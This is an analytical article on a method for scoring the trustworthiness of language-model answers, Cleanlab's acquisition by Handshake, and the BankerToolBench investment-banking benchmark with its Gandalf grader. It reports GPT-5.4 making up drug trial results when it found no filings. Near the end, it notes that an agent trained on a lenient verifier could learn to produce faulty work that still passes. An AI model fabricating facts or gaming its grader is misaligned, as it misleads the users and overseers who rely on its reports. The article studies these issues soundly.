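Language models can produce false answers that read as fluently as true ones, a problem called hallucination. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, Chen and Mueller (2023) proposed BSDetector, a method for scoring how trustworthy an answer is. Jiuhai Chen, the first author, was affiliated with Cleanlab and the University of Maryland, and the paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2024. BSDetector needs no extra training or access to the model's internals, so it works on commercial models that users can reach only by sending and receiving text.

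The first part of the score measures consistency. After the model answers a question, the method samples five more answers to it, with more randomness and an instruction to reason step by step. A smaller language model then estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the original, and 1 minus that probability is the similarity, s. Because the smaller model is unreliable on very short answers, the method also includes an exact-match score, r, which is 1 if the new answer matches the original and 0 if it doesn't. Each new answer scores 0.8s + 0.2r, and the average of the five is the consistency score, O.

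For the second part, the method shows the model its original answer and asks whether it is correct, incorrect or uncertain, then asks again whether it is really sure. The replies count as 1, 0 and 0.5, and their average is S. Chen and Mueller chose multiple-choice questions because models that rated their confidence from 0 to 100 nearly always gave themselves more than 90. The final score is

C = βO + (1 − β)S, with β = 0.7.

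Suppose the model's answer to an arithmetic problem is 42, and the five new answers are 42, 42, 42, 36 and 40. The three matching answers each score 1. If the smaller model gives the other two a similarity of 0.1, they each score 0.08, so O is 3.16 / 5, or about 0.63. Asked about its answer, the model first replies "correct" and then "not sure", so S is 0.75. The final score is 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.67. (Chen and Mueller write that β should be larger the more one trusts the model's judgment of itself. In their formula, it should be smaller.)

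If the model has learned a common misconception, all five new answers may repeat the error, and O will be 1. The second part of the score is meant to catch such cases, but even if the model rates its own answer as incorrect both times, the score is still 0.70. That is higher than in the example above, where the answer may well have been right. Often the model will rate the wrong answer as correct, which brings the score close to 1. Both parts rely on the same model, so they can miss the same errors, and a high score is only as reliable as the model's confidence in its answer.

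Chen and Mueller tested the method on two OpenAI models. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. They also used BSDetector to improve answers, by generating five candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. These were the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Test | AUROC: simple resampling | AUROC: self-judgment alone | AUROC: BSDetector | Accuracy: one answer | Accuracy: best of five |
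|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 | 47.47% | 69.44% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 | 75.30% | 82.00% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 | 73.50% | 76.00% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 72.72% | 73.22% |

The 22-point gain on GSM8K was by far the largest, but it took ten times the computation of a single answer. Some of the gain probably comes from step-by-step reasoning. The prompt for the comparison answers asked for reasoning and the original prompt did not, so the method tends to pick the candidate that agrees with more careful work. Without that instruction, the AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.951 to 0.837. A majority vote among several reasoned answers might have achieved much of the same improvement, but the accuracy results compare the method only with a single answer. The figures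 are also dated, because current models routinely reason before answering and make few mistakes on school mathematics.

The score has remained more useful for choosing which automated grades to recheck. Developers often have one language model grade another's answers, and Chen and Mueller found that GPT-4 graded trivia answers correctly only 83.67% of the time. When people rechecked the grades with the lowest BSDetector scores, the results improved more than when they rechecked the same number at random.

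### The commercial product and outside tests

Cleanlab turned this research into the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), a paid service that attaches a trust score to each answer. Mueller told Cerebral Valley that the company also used TLM in its own software to clean text datasets, and that on question answering TLM "can produce 10% more accurate answers than GPT-4". Choosing the best of several answers, as in the paper, could produce such a gain. But he did not name a test or say whether he meant ten percentage points or a tenth more correct answers, so the claim is hard to check. The paper's results do not confirm or refute it, because they are for BSDetector on older models rather than for TLM.

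*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), by Ou, Liang and colleagues at Nanjing University, independently tests the published method, though not TLM. It compares 21 ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty and reports seven measures. Three, including AUROC, assess how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Another three assess whether answers given with, say, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The seventh tracks how the error rate changes as a system answers more of the questions. The AUROC figures are the ones to compare with Chen and Mueller's.

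BSDetector did very well on mathematics and poorly on general knowledge. The table shows AUROC when the models reasoned before answering. Deg, one of the two best methods overall, measures how much all the sampled answers agree with one another, without asking the model to judge its own answers.

| Model | GSM8K: BSDetector | GSM8K: Deg | TriviaQA: BSDetector | TriviaQA: Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
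| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

On GSM8K, BSDetector had the highest AUROC of any method for all four models. On TriviaQA, it was barely better than guessing with the two Llama models. When the models answered without reasoning first, its AUROC on GSM8K fell below 0.5 for three of the four, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Ou and colleagues place it in the third tier across all seven measures in that setting.

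These models are small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and a method that asks a model to judge itself should work worst when the model is weak. The results for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, fit this explanation only in part. When DeepSeek-V3 answered without reasoning first, BSDetector scored 0.81 on GSM8K, the best of the seven methods tested, but only 0.58 on TriviaQA and 0.45 on a programming test. So BSDetector can help spot wrong answers, especially in mathematics, but the broader claim that it beats the alternatives across different kinds of question does not hold up.

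### Mueller's views on data and reliability

Mueller's main public argument is that companies put too much effort into models and too little into data. This is the idea behind data-centric AI, which keeps the model fixed and improves its training data. In the Cerebral Valley interview, he points out that the leading AI companies already spend huge sums on people who check and select data, though outsiders rarely notice. Better data also remains useful when a new model comes out, whereas work on tuning the old model may not.

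Mueller gives the example of a company that trains a language model on its customer-service logs, only to find that it performs worse than GPT-4 with a good prompt. He blames the logs, which contain irrelevant exchanges and bad answers that the model learns to imitate. He says that several companies cleaned such data, repeated the training with no other change, and got half of GPT-4's error rate on their own task. He also says that few large companies had a working system for answering employees' questions from internal documents because the documents were often duplicated or out of date.

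Mueller was selling data-cleaning software when he said this, and he gave no details that would let anyone check the figures. The 2021 study supports a more limited version of the argument, that the case for cleaning is stronger when the data are worse. Label errors are common even in datasets researchers have used for years, but on ImageNet they did not change which models ranked highest.

Mueller does not think software should clean data alone. Cleanlab's system suggests corrections and leaves the decision to a person because, as he puts it, the system "doesn't know where your data came from" or what a business will use the data for. He also expects language models to go on making mistakes, so he thinks businesses need trustworthy confidence scores. They can then act on the reliable answers and send the doubtful ones to someone who can check them.

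Cleanlab similarly went from describing its work as fixing datasets to describing it as supervising AI agents. It came to promise on its website, "We make AI safe to trust", where "safe" means that a company's AI system gives accurate answers and follows the rules set for it. Mueller does not appear to have taken a public position on wider risks from AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems.

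## What has Mueller worked on since Handshake bought Cleanlab?

Mueller's main published work at Handshake is BankerToolBench, a benchmark from April 2026 that tests whether AI agents can do the work of junior investment bankers. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and spreadsheet software. Mueller gives his title as "Director, AI Research" on his own page.

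### Why Handshake bought Cleanlab

Northcutt announced the sale on January 28, 2026. AI developers buy training data from companies that hire experts to write it. In *Letter from the CEO* (2026), Northcutt wrote that such companies had been finding their experts through Handshake's career network. Handshake began selling the data itself, and within seven months its sales were running at $100 million a year. Northcutt said it still lacked a research group that could work with the AI developers, and that Cleanlab would fill that role.

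The demand exists because agents are hard to train for most jobs. Programming is an exception, because programmers have left a huge public record of their work and a computer can check code by running it. A petroleum engineer who combines well data, old files and specialist software leaves little record of that work online. Handshake therefore finds people who have done such jobs, recreates their files and software, and has them write tasks with standards for grading the results, according to Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). In August 2026, chief executive Garrett Lord put revenue from this business at about $1 billion, compared with just over $200 million a year from campus recruiting. Handshake pays 60% to 70% of the $1 billion to the experts.

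Customers can easily switch between suppliers of this kind of data. In *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, the investor research firm Sacra presents the purchase of Cleanlab as a move into evaluations and training environments, which would be harder for customers to replace.

Handshake seems to have wanted the people more than the products. Sacra's *Handshake acqui-hires Cleanlab for data quality* reports that nine employees joined. Cleanlab had 29 at the time of Mueller's Cerebral Valley interview, so either the company had shrunk or most of the staff did not move. Datasite (2026), which tracks company sales, lists the deal as completed on undisclosed terms. Northcutt promised that the cleanlab package would remain open source under the Apache 2.0 license, which is more permissive than its previous license. He did not mention the future of the Trustworthy Language Model.

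### The banking tasks

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) has 27 named authors. Elaine Lau is first, Mueller is second to last, and Francisco Guzmán is last. The list also includes Northcutt, Athalye, and Mueller's CROWDLAB coauthors Hui Wen Goh and Ulyana Tkachenko. In machine learning, the last places often go to senior researchers, and Mueller is one of four authors who give a contact address. This suggests he had a leading role, but there is no breakdown of who did what.

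The benchmark has 100 tasks. One is to build a spreadsheet model of the software company Datadog buying PagerDuty, showing whether the purchase would raise or lower Datadog's earnings per share if Datadog paid in cash, in stock, or half in each. The agent gets a folder of files and can search market data and company filings. It has no internet access, and its sources stop at a set date in the past, so every AI model works from the same information.

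To decide which tasks to include, Lau and colleagues surveyed 322 bankers about their work and interviewed eight senior ones. Another 172 bankers, all with at least two years' experience, then spent more than 5,700 hours writing and reviewing the tasks. Each writer started from a job they had done at their bank and phrased the request much as a senior colleague had. They then did the work themselves, which took five hours on average and up to 21.

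Next, the author compared the finished files with an AI agent's attempt and wrote a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria for grading the work. A second banker reviewed everything, and the two revised it until both were satisfied. Two more bankers then had to accept the task. At first, committees of bankers struggled to agree on criteria, and rubrics for similar tasks varied widely, so Handshake gave them criteria drafted by a language model and templates that needed only the key values filled in.

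The rubrics average 150 criteria, with weights of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). The score for a task is

Score = 100 × Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and pᵢ is 1 if the work passes that criterion and 0 if it fails. Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights of 10, 5, 3 and 1. Work that passes the first and third earns 13 of 19 points, or 68%.

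In a long rubric, a single serious error lowers the score very little. If the weights add up to 600, failing one critical criterion lowers it by less than two points. Lau and colleagues point out that even work that scores above 95 may be unfit to show a client.

### How the models did in April 2026

Lau and colleagues tested nine models, running each one three times per task:

| Model | Average score |
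|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM 5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 42.6 |
| Grok 4 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4 |

GPT-5.4 passed every critical criterion on only 2% of the tasks, and no other model did so on more than 1%. On the Datadog task, GPT-5.4 did the calculations in its own program and pasted the results into the spreadsheet as fixed numbers, so nothing would have updated if a banker had changed the purchase price. The work scored 22. The two Claude models made this mistake throughout, in spreadsheets that otherwise looked polished. On another task, which required comparing several drugs and citing sources, GPT-5.4 found no filings for one drug and made up the trial results.

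To find out what the scores mean in practice, Lau and colleagues asked 21 bankers to rate work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as is). None of the 172 ratings was a 5. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* overstates this result, because the benchmark's total of 502 bankers includes everyone who answered a survey or wrote a task, and the ratings covered only two of the nine models.

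Lau and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as acceptable and found that a cutoff score of 80 best predicted such a rating. GPT-5.4 reached 80 on 16% of tasks, and on 13% it did so in all three runs. Four of the nine models reached 80 on 4% of tasks or less.

The 16% doesn't measure how much of the work bankers would accept. Work that scored above 80 was 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as work that scored below. That ratio would be about the same whether bankers accepted 60% of the higher-scoring work and 18% of the rest, or 20% and 6%. Lau and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same ratings, which probably makes the threshold look more accurate than it is.

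The scores are more convincing as a way to rank models. In a blind comparison of work by GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, the bankers' overall preference matched the scores 97.8% of the time, leaving out ties. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores are much closer, it matched 75.9% of the time.

All of these models are now old, and it is hard to say how current ones would do. The only model on LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* leaderboard is MiniMax M3, a Chinese model released in June 2026, with a score of 76.1%. MiniMax ran the test itself and graded it with another of its own models, so the score is not comparable with the 58.1 for GPT-5.4.

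Newer models do well on another set of banking tasks, from Mercor, a rival data company. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* gives success rates of 71.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 69.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Those tasks are easier; according to Lau and colleagues, they take people 1.4 hours on average, and only 17% require the agent to produce a file.

### Handshake's interest in the result

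Lau and colleagues conclude that models could improve significantly with more training on banking data. Handshake sells expert-made training data, so it benefits if AI developers believe this.

The finding that the models did badly is fairly reliable, because Handshake published the tasks, the rubrics and the grading program, so anyone can repeat the test. But the bankers wrote each rubric after seeing an AI agent's attempt, so they may have included more of the mistakes that AI makes and fewer of those that people make.

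The evidence about training is weaker. Scores rose when the bankers added background knowledge and formatting advice to the requests, so the models lacked some of what bankers know. But this also means a user can get part of the improvement without new training, by writing a more detailed request.

Lau and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models on 80 of the tasks and tested them on the other 20. On a scale from 0 to 1, the better of two training methods raised the smaller model's score from 0.01 to 0.13 and the larger one's from 0.03 to 0.14. The researchers describe the smaller model's gain as 13-fold. But both models produced almost nothing usable before training, so the experiment does not show how much a model that already scores 0.58 would gain.

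### Gandalf, the automatic grader

With 150 criteria per task, having people grade every model would be slow and expensive, so Handshake built Gandalf, a verifier, which is a program that grades an agent's work. Many verifiers convert the work to text and ask a language model to grade it, but the conversion can lose important information. If a spreadsheet cell contains the formula =B2*B3 and displays 30, the text may contain only the 30, as if someone had typed it in.

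Gandalf is itself an agent. It opens the files in their original format, reads the formulas, runs its own code, and can search the same databases as the agent it is grading. For example, one criterion requires first-year earnings per share of about $2.70, give or take five cents. Gandalf can find the cell, check the number and trace the formula behind it before recording a pass or fail. It also receives written guidance on investment banking conventions. Lau and colleagues ran it on Google's Gemini 3 Flash for about 50 cents per task.

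To test Gandalf, two bankers independently graded 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. Gandalf agreed with the final grades 88.2% of the time, while the two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. This does not make Gandalf better than a banker, because the two figures measure different things. Compared with the final grades, one banker was right 90.9% of the time and the other 85.8%, so Gandalf falls between them. (The comparison favors the bankers a little, since the final grades came partly from their own.)

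Gandalf is also lenient. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the work had failed, and failed about 7% of those that the work had met. These rates imply that Gandalf passed about 62% of the criteria when the correct figure was about 58%, so the models' scores may be a few points too high. Gandalf did worst at judging whether the work followed instructions, where it passed 40% of the criteria that the work had failed.

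In November 2026, *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar et al., 2026) compared Gandalf with three other verifiers. Mueller is not among the seven authors, though Athalye and Guzmán are. The team had bankers grade 2,464 criteria from 24 tasks in a revised version of the benchmark. The longest rubric for these tasks had 128 criteria, so the revision seems to have shortened the rubrics, and scores on the two versions may not be comparable. The team also tried the verifiers on personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages.

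| Verifier | What it examines | Errors on banking tasks | Errors on assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Original files, using the agent's own tools | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Files converted to text | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | A log of the agent's actions | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, in a fixed series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

On the banking tasks, Gandalf's main advantage over its closest rival was cost. It graded all 24 tasks for $9.81, while Archipelago's most accurate version did almost as well for $46.73. The small gap in accuracy suggests that converted text is enough to check most criteria, although Lau and colleagues had said in April that Archipelago's approach was "fundamentally incapable" of checking criteria about formulas, which may be true of some. Gandalf had a much larger lead over Archipelago on the assistant tasks, where a verifier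 may have to find out whether an agent sent a message. Handshake has not released those tasks, so outsiders cannot repeat that test.

Dücker and colleagues also found that removing Gandalf's database tools or its banking guidance did not measurably reduce its accuracy. They suggest that the database tools added little because the agents had already saved the data they looked up and many criteria state the expected number. Gandalf made the most errors in judging visual presentation (16.1%) and in tracing a number from one part of the work to another (15.4%). The second weakness matters more here because Lau and colleagues had named inconsistency between files as one of the main obstacles for agents.

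Developers can also use a verifier's grades as rewards when they train an agent, and leniency may be a bigger problem there. An agent trained on Gandalf's grades could learn to produce the kinds of faulty work that Gandalf passes. Lau and colleagues saw no sign of this in their small training experiment. They consider Gandalf accurate enough for training because it exceeds a threshold of about 85%, which comes from a paper by Andreas Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, who all work on Handshake's research. Dücker and colleagues did not test whether a more accurate verifier produces a better agent.
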